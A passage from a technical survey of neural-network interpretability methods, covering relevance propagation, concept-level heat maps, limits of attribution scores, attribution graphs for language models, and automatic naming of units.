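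*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the basic LRP rule, gradient times activation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all multiply a unit's activation by a coefficient for how the rest of the network responds to it. The methods differ only in the coefficient. In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, the basic rule with biases counted as inputs gives exactly the same scores as gradient times activation, so LRP can give different scores there only through its modified rules.

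All these methods can give a high score to a unit that is unrelated to the correct answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* presents this as a shortcoming of LRP, integrated gradients, Shapley values and several other methods. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, a second measures only the noise, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. With readings of 7 and 2, the output is 5 and the scores are 7 and −2. The second sensor carries no information about the signal by itself, but the model used it, and removing it would change the output. The score of −2 therefore describes the model correctly, and would mislead only a reader who took it to mean that the second sensor detects the signal.

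### One heat map per unit

An LRP heat map of an image combines the relevance that reached each pixel through every channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate the channels again. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) takes two steps:

1. Run LRP from the chosen class back to the layer of interest and add up each channel's relevance over all positions. This gives every channel a score.
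2. For each channel to be displayed, set the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero and continue back to the pixels.

Suppose a network gives a dog photograph a "dog" logit of 10, and a fur channel receives 4 of that as relevance and an eye channel receives 1. If the rules lose no relevance, the values in the fur channel's heat map add up to 4 and those in the eye channel's add up to 1, and summing the heat maps of all the channels gives the ordinary LRP heat map.

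CRP blocks relevance after the network has finished its run. Score-CAM changes the image and ablation changes activations, but CRP changes neither, so it can't show what the network would have done without a channel. A CRP heat map shows which pixels counted for or against one class through a given channel, whereas an activation map is the same for every class.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heat map mostly highlighted the head. It couldn't show whether colour or shape mattered there, or how the head compared with the feathers. Using CRP, Achtibat and colleagues found two channels at the head, one for red spots and one for black eyes, and two channels for dots on the body, one of which had the highest score of all. They named the channels themselves after looking at images on which each one had been highly relevant.

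The analyst can also block channels in more than one layer to find out which earlier channels a later one relied on. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a VGG16 channel that the researchers labelled "animal on branch" drew its relevance from earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers, among others.

### Channels that fire alike but count differently

The researchers' best example of the difference between activity and relevance comes from four channels in a late layer of a VGG16. All four respond to buttons or keys, and their activation maps look partly alike on photographs of laptops and of remote controls. Someone trying to simplify the network might reasonably merge them into one "button" unit. CRP gave them quite different roles:

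| Channel | Responds to | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Typical keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | Slightly negative or none |

Channel 446 also mattered for a third class, typewriter keyboards. The network apparently uses small differences between the channels to tell similar objects apart, which a display of activations would not show. However, the signs in the table depend on the LRP rules. A good check would be to remove channel 357 on a photograph of a remote control, which should raise the "remote control" logit.

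Single channels aren't always the best units for such a display. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1 and coefficients of 1, which give scores of 3 and 1. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the direction halfway between the two channels scores 4 and the direction at right angles to it scores 0, so one unit now accounts for the same total. Chormai and colleagues search for rotations that concentrate relevance in this way. In one photograph that VGG16 classified as basketball, four groups of directions roughly separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

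### Rules for transformers

Transformers contain operations, such as multiplication, that neither the plain gradient nor the basic LRP rule handles well. An attention head multiplies the information at each token by an attention weight, and the network computes both numbers from the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the information is 4, the product is 2. Gradient times activation gives each number a score of 2, so the scores add up to 4, twice the product. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers, gives each number half of the product, so the scores add up to 2.

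A second difficulty is the softmax, which produces the attention weights and makes them add up to 1. Suppose two tokens carry the same information, with a value of 4, and each gets half of the attention, so the output is 4. Lowering one token's attention score moves attention to the other and leaves the output at 4. Both scores therefore have a gradient of zero, and neither token seems to matter. This is another case of self-repair, within a single attention head. GIM, one of the newer methods, corrects for it by changing the backward pass through the softmax.

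RelP, from 2025, has the same form as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Arora and colleagues point out that AttnLRP, RelP and GIM all modify gradient times activation by replacing the usual backward rules for some parts of the transformer. They still take about as much compute as one backward pass.

Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution instead learns the scores by training. Every unit starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method picks a random number *k*, leaves roughly the *k* highest-scoring units unchanged, and moves the others towards their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The researchers prove that the first adjustment follows activation difference times gradient, and that after one step of plain gradient descent the scores equal, on average, a weighted form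 of integrated gradients.

On a public benchmark for finding the important parts of language models, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 and the next-best method scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked parts, replaces the rest, and measures what share of the model's original logit difference remains, averaged over different numbers of parts. A score of 1 would mean that the selected parts matched the original difference on average. At 5.6, they favoured the answer more than five times as strongly as the whole model did, which is not obviously more faithful. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure based on how often the model's answer stays the same, on which their method also did well. In these tests, the method learned one ranking for a whole task from many pairs of inputs, so it isn't a direct replacement for methods that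 explain a single prediction.

### Relevance scores with error control

A network has so many units that some will look relevant by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) combines CRP scores with statistical tests to guard against this. The paper applies this method, called CUTTIE, to a network that reads a stretch of DNA and predicts how accessible it is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. People can't judge a heat map of DNA letters by eye as they can with a photograph, so it is important to know which units deserve further analysis.

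CRP first gives each unit a relevance score for every sequence and cell type. CUTTIE then groups units with strongly correlated scores into clusters, and these into larger clusters, up to the whole layer. It tests whether a cluster's scores for a cell type provide information about the accessibility measured in that cell type that the scores of the layer's other units don't. It tests the whole layer first, and tests a smaller cluster only if the larger one containing it has passed.

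The threshold is stricter for smaller clusters. In a layer of 100 units with an error rate of 5 percent, the whole layer needs a *p*-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of 10 units needs 0.005 and a single unit 0.0005. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of any false finding in the layer is at most 5 percent. Testing clusters also helps when two units carry the same information. Neither adds anything to the other, so each can fail its own test while the pair passes.

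The heat maps of the units that passed matched known regulatory motifs (short DNA patterns that proteins recognise) in cell types where earlier studies had found those motifs active. This supports the method, but the guarantee applies to a whole population of sequences, so a cluster that passes may have played no part in the prediction for a given sequence. A unit like the noise sensor could also pass, because it adds information once the other reading is known.

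### A limit on scores that add up

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that scores with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can be no better than random guessing for some questions about a model. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It concerns input features, but a layer's activations are the inputs to the rest of the network, so the same concern applies to hidden units.

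A single unit is enough to see the problem. Suppose it has a baseline of 0 and a value of 2, and compare three ways in which the output could depend on it:

| Output as the unit rises from 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1, then stays flat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily at half the unit's rate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rises to 1.5, then falls | 1 | 1 | −1 |

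Any complete method must give the unit a score of 1 in all three cases, because the output rises from 0 to 1 and there is no other unit to share the score. A small increase in the unit would leave the output unchanged in the first case, raise it in the second and lower it in the third. Readers can see which of these would happen from the plain gradient, but not from the score. LRP isn't linear in general, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it, but it would also give 1 each time because it conserves relevance.

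The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that the scores are useless for such questions on some models, but not that this is true of every trained network. It also leaves open whether scores should be judged by these questions. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) argues that a Shapley value describes how much an input contributed to the height of the output, so testing it as a measure of slope misunderstands it. A feature's Shapley value can also be zero at one point even though the model depends on the feature elsewhere, just as a cosine is zero at some points but not everywhere.

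They show that all of Bilodeau's tests become easy if the analyst computes the score at several nearby values instead of one. If the value of the unit in the table rose from 2 to 2.2, the score would stay at 1 in the first case, rise to 1.1 in the second and fall to 0.8 in the third.

Enouen and Liu think interactions are the more serious limitation. Shapley values divide a joint effect equally among the features involved, and they prove that the values can be used to answer every question about a class of models only if the models have no interactions. They suggest training a model that only adds up separate effects and comparing its accuracy with the original's. In their test on photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network was right 65.0 percent of the time and the additive one 33.2 percent, so Shapley values for image patches probably leave out a lot of what the network does.

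*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly describes Bilodeau's result as unsurprising for highly nonlinear models, and proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It scores groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features. This is a serious problem for learning which features matter in the world. It matters less for explaining one prediction by one network, because a retrained network could rank the features differently without making the first ranking wrong.

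Other researchers avoid the theorem by giving up its assumptions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method whose scores deliberately don't add up to the prediction. Arora and colleagues say that Matryoshka Attribution is exempt because it learns only a ranking, which stays the same if every score shifts by a constant. They add that it directly optimises a stated goal, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. But a ranking contains even less information about slope than a score does, so a method can be exempt from the theorem and still be unable to answer the questions the theorem covers. To answer those questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly. In the single-unit example, one extra run with the unit at 2.2 would give the answer.

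## Graphs of the features behind one language-model output

A list of relevance scores shows which units mattered to an output, but not how they affected each other. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows (called edges) for their estimated effects on each other and on the output. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed the version that most later work builds on. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied this version to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

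### A stand-in for the feed-forward blocks

Tracing one feature's effect on another is hard because the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) between them are nonlinear. An SAE doesn't solve this, since it only rewrites the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time, so its features can replace the block's neurons.

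Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and every later one. If **a**ₖ holds the feature activations at layer *k*, and **W**ₖₘ holds the learned weights from those features to layer *m*, the predicted output of the block in layer *m* is

**ŷ**ₘ = Σₖ **W**ₖₘ**a**ₖ, for all layers *k* up to *m*

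Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, which ordinary transcoders represent as a chain of nearly identical features. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When the researchers replaced all the feed-forward blocks with its predictions, the model's top guess for the next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Training also takes a lot of computing time. They estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end processor, and that training 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

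### Computing the edges

The stand-in changes the answer half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors used in normalization. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

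After these changes, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

edge = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛₜ adds up every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is gradient times activation again, but here the gradient is constant, so the product is exact for the stand-in model.

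Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.2. The three edges are 2, 1.2 and −0.2, so "say Austin" receives a total input of 3. One backward pass from "say Austin" computes all its incoming edges, and the software repeats this for other features and for the most likely output tokens. Prompt tokens are also nodes and, like error nodes, have only outgoing edges.

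### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to discard most of them:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value, and divide it by the total of the edges entering the same node. The inputs to each node now add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*.
2. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edges: *B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*
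3. Score each node by its total influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Keep the top nodes that together account for about 80 percent of all influence.
4. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input, multiplied by the target node's own score. Keep the top edges that account for about 98 percent of the total.

For example, if "say Austin" supplies 60 percent of the input to the output token and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", then "Texas" has an influence of 0.3 through this path. Because the first step discards signs, two paths with opposite effects both count as influential, even if they cancel out. Influence is therefore a guide to which features to display, not an estimate of the effect of ablating them. Still, on 20 prompts, it predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's direct edge to the output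 did, and much better than its activation did.

The thresholds are arbitrary, as the researchers say, and they change the graph a good deal. These are the results for one prompt about an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default settings, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

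Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, averaged so that influential nodes count for more. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output along paths with no error nodes. Suppose the output gets 90 percent of its input from one feature and 10 percent from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although most of the output's immediate input is explained. Completeness falls in the table after pruning because discarded nodes count as errors.

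On another prompt, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Both measures describe only the stand-in model, so a graph could score well on them and still show a mechanism the real model doesn't use.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, and that it also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

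The researchers looked at the text on which each feature was most active, named the features, and grouped those with similar roles into "supernodes". In the simplified graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested the graph on the real model by clamping each group to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California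 ones, the model output "Sacramento".

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the swap in Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 percent.

The swap is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names. It is weaker evidence about how much they contributed to the original answer, because multiplying a feature by −4 inserts a strong opposing signal instead of just removing it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

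Some confirmations are also nearly guaranteed. If a graph shows A activating B, B activating C and C promoting a word, then inhibiting A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment uses the same weights and frozen attention as the graph. Only the effects on C and the word really test the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

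### What the user decides

Anthropic released the software in May 2025 as an open-source library, circuit-tracer. It works with several small and medium-sized models, including Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B and versions of Qwen3 with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also make graphs without code on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal features of language models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs partially reveal a model's internal steps.

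The interface has four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph, where the user can click on any node. The second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects. The third shows the texts on which the selected feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The fourth shows a smaller graph of the nodes the user has pinned.

The software calculates the edges, but the user chooses the prompt, the output to explain and the pruning thresholds, then decides which nodes to pin and how to group and name them. By default, circuit-tracer graphs cover the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95 percent of the probability. The user can also choose to explain the difference between two logits.

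Grouping features takes judgement. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital", each for different spellings or contexts. They merged the three because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. In a graph about Michael Jordan, they put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

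Researchers can also mislabel features. In a study of addition, they checked each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active for any sum ending in 5. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes in graphs about refusals or medical advice would be harder to catch.

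The final simplified diagram also leaves out nodes that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". They chose not to measure how much of the computation these diagrams cover. The completeness of the pruned graph is therefore weak evidence for the completeness of the small diagram that most readers see.

Since August 2025, users have been able to test a graph on Neuronpedia by changing the strength of a node or group of nodes. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows this for the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also add features that aren't in the graph, and adding one for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

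### What a graph can miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Frozen attention is one of the main reasons the graphs fail. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that information moved from the first "Sally" to the output. It could not show the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that name.

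Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. Before the softmax, an attention head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the product of the residual streams at the two positions. If an SAE describes each residual stream as a sum of feature directions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

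score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ*g*ⱼ(**d**ᵢᵀ**M****d**ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here *f*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the feature activations at the attending token and the attended token, the **d**s are the features' directions, and **M** is a matrix of the head's weights. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so a user can trace an edge to the heads that contribute to it, and then to the pairs of features that contribute to those heads' attention.

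In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

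The fix has drawbacks. It uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear. It also explains the score for one pair of tokens, but how much a head attends to a token depends on the scores of the other tokens too. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method showed that heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features on that option, but error nodes hid much of how the model had recognised the answer as correct.

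Public tools added support for attention in April 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B based on work by the research group OpenMOSS, which replaces the attention layers with sparse features as well. Attention features appear as triangles, and selecting one lists the features, individually and in pairs, that made it attend from one position to another. The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph but reports no tests of whether such graphs are more faithful.

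Error nodes alone can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The transcoder's training data probably included little text with such scrambling.

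Graphs also omit inactive features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. A graph explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan would have to include the "can't answer" features that stayed inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two. This works if the user already suspects what might be missing.

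Another problem is that the stand-in may reach the same activations as the real model by a different route, and cross-layer transcoders can cause this. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders merged each set of features into one, so the graph no longer showed this mutual reinforcement, even though it may well occur in the real model.

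To measure the mismatch, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. They conclude that their graphs are accurate at a coarse level and less reliable over many layers. They treat each graph as a source of hypotheses to test and hope to train future transcoders to match the model's mechanisms as well as its activations.

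### Automating the work

An experienced user needs about two hours to interpret one prompt, according to a Neuronpedia podcast cited in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025). This is an informal estimate, and beginners may need much longer. Birardi says in a blog post about the project that he spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand before developing an automatic method.

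His method, probe prompting, tests each feature on variations of the prompt. It uses a language model to generate relevant concepts and new prompts with the same structure but different content, such as another state. Fixed rules then sort the features by how they respond. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 percent of the prompts counts as a detector for that word. A feature in a later layer that peaks on words like "is", just before the answer, counts as a feature for outputting a particular word.

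Birardi tried this on five short prompts with Gemma-2-2B. The selected features had an average completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs, and a replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70. These scores don't measure how good the grouping is, because any grouping of the same nodes would get the same scores.

He compared his grouping with two standard clustering methods on the Michael Jordan prompt. Features within his groups had an average activation similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.13 and 0.42 for the other methods. However, his rules group features by how they respond to the probe prompts, and this comparison measures much the same thing. He didn't intervene on any features, so it isn't known whether the groups affect the output as their names suggest. He estimates that the method takes 10 to 20 minutes per prompt.

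*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process and tests the results by intervention. It uses neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as units and describes each neuron with two lists of gradient-based scores. One list shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits.

ADAG groups neurons whose input and output lists are both similar. It sets negative similarities to zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output,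 compared with 10 percent for k-means, a common clustering method. The user has to choose the number of groups.

Language models then write descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's scores from a description, and the correlation between its predictions and the true scores measures the description's quality. On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas prompt, the machine-written descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while an expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison favours the machine-written descriptions because the researchers used the same measure to choose the best of 20 attempts.

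On the Dallas prompt, the model originally gave "Austin" a 96.5 percent probability. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. These effects didn't require multiplying the groups' activations by strongly negative numbers. Most groups had little effect on their own.

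Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its answers. Setting a group labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88 percent, as expected from its label, though it also made more answers incoherent. Setting another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", to zero lowered the rate to 0 percent, the opposite of what its label would lead one to expect.

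## Putting names, examples and summaries to the units

Naming a unit is a separate step from scoring it and usually relies on different data, so a name can be wrong even if the score is right. Suppose removing channel 138 lowers the gardening logit by 2, and the display labels the channel "plate". If the channel responds to any pale, round shape, the score of 2 is still correct, but readers will wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on plates.

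### Matching channels with labelled regions

Network Dissection, the method that Zhou and colleagues used to name the channels in their gardening and fishing examples, compares each channel with a large set of labelled images. The labels cover 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects, and most of them mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The method has four steps:

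1. Run the network on every image and find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and mark the regions above this threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked regions share with the labelled regions by the area that either of them covers. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).
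4. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a channel's marked regions cover 100,000 pixels across all the images, the regions labelled "plant" cover 160,000, and 20,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 20,000 / 240,000, or 0.083. The channel can therefore be called "plant" even though 80 percent of its strongest responses are outside the labelled plants.

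The researchers asked people to judge the names. Raters saw fifteen images with the channel's regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the channel's top images. These are the shares of favourable votes for the five convolutional layers of AlexNet:

| Layer | Network Dissection's names | Names written by people |
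|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 71% | 91% |

The comparison favours the human names, because it includes only channels whose human name had already passed a similar vote. Still, the success rate was 71 percent in the best layer, so a display of ten channels could easily contain three doubtful names. For texture names in the last layer, the rate was only 39 percent.

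Some disagreements were about how to describe the same images. People called one channel a "windows" detector, while Network Dissection matched it with the texture "chequered". Either name might suit the top images, but only "chequered" would lead a reader to expect a response to a chessboard. Network Dissection can only use names from its own labels, and it keeps only the best match when several concepts qualify. The choice of images can also affect the name. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) distinguishes whether a unit gets the same name from different datasets from whether that name is accurate.

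Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best published examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. In one network, as many as 37 channels matched "airplane". He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it would impair predictions that depend on the concept. Overlap with labelled regions does not measure the effect of removing a unit.

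Part of the low overlap comes from the method itself. If a channel's marked regions cover 0.5 percent of the images and a concept covers 10 percent, the IoU can't exceed 0.05 even if every marked region lies inside the concept. A low IoU may therefore mean that the channel responds to a small part of the concept, or that the name is wrong. Freiesleben's point about function is harder to answer. A relevance score estimates what the channel did in this prediction, but a high score for an "airplane" channel doesn't show that airplanes mattered unless the name is right.

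### Examples chosen by activation or by relevance

Many displays show reference examples and let readers work out the concept for themselves. The usual choice is the images on which the channel is most active. Achtibat and colleagues object that the network may make little use of the channel on those images. Their alternative, Relevance Maximization (RelMax), selects the images on which the channel has the highest relevance for a given class, as calculated by CRP's backward pass. The two methods look for the images *x* that maximise

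activation: Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*)

relevance: Σᵢ *R*ᵢ(*x* | class)

where *i* runs over the positions in the channel's map. Suppose a channel's activations add up to 10 on a photograph of a striped shirt and 6 on one with a printed caption, while its relevance is 0.2 on the first and 3 on the second. Ranking by activation would put the shirt first, and ranking by relevance would put the caption first.

The researchers' main example is a photograph that a VGG16 classified as a safe. The heat map highlighted a watermark across the middle of the image. The channels responsible seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images in which these channels were most relevant showed that the network used them for written characters. Many ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles, mops and can openers carry similar watermarks, which the network had learned to treat as evidence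 for those classes. By setting the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another, the researchers found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but had not been decisive.

"White strokes" reasonably describes what these channels respond to, but "written characters" is more useful for explaining this prediction because it directs the reader to the watermark. That name would be wrong elsewhere, since one of the same channels was also relevant for spider webs and for pumas, where it responded to whiskers. Unlike a single fixed name, RelMax can account for this by choosing separate examples for each class.

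When a display ranks units by LRP or CRP scores and chooses their example images with RelMax, the same propagation rules determine both the ranking and the examples. A flaw in the rules could therefore affect both and make them appear to confirm each other. Showing the most activating images alongside the most relevant ones would let readers see when the two sets differ.

### Descriptions written by language models

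Naming methods have gradually moved away from fixed lists of labels. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes how later methods for image networks combined labels with logical operators, and then began to write free text. For language models, the descriptions are now usually free text written by other language models.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce produced one of the largest sets of neuron descriptions. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* covers all 458,752 feed-forward (MLP) neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, the researchers searched chat conversations and web pages for the excerpts on which it was most active. A language model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and wrote a description. It did this 25 times per neuron with varying excerpts. Another model, called the simulator, then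 used each description to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the true activations.

Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Both sound plausible, so a reader who saw only the first would have no reason to doubt it.

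On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by one of the researchers. The researcher could see the simulator's scores and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have raised their scores. With a different simulator that had no such training, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the researcher's. The automatic descriptions therefore seem about as good as a careful person's by this measure, but the scores depend heavily on the simulator. The main advantage of the automatic descriptions is that they are cheap, at about 5 cents per neuron. The researcher needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, which would come to more than 27,000 hours for the whole model.

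The descriptions cover only the excerpts with the highest activations, which is a particular problem when explaining a single prediction. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution scores can have activations outside this range. The name may then describe text quite unlike the current input. For example, the researchers found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. A display that ranks neurons by relevance could score such a neuron correctly and put it near the top under a name that could confuse readers.

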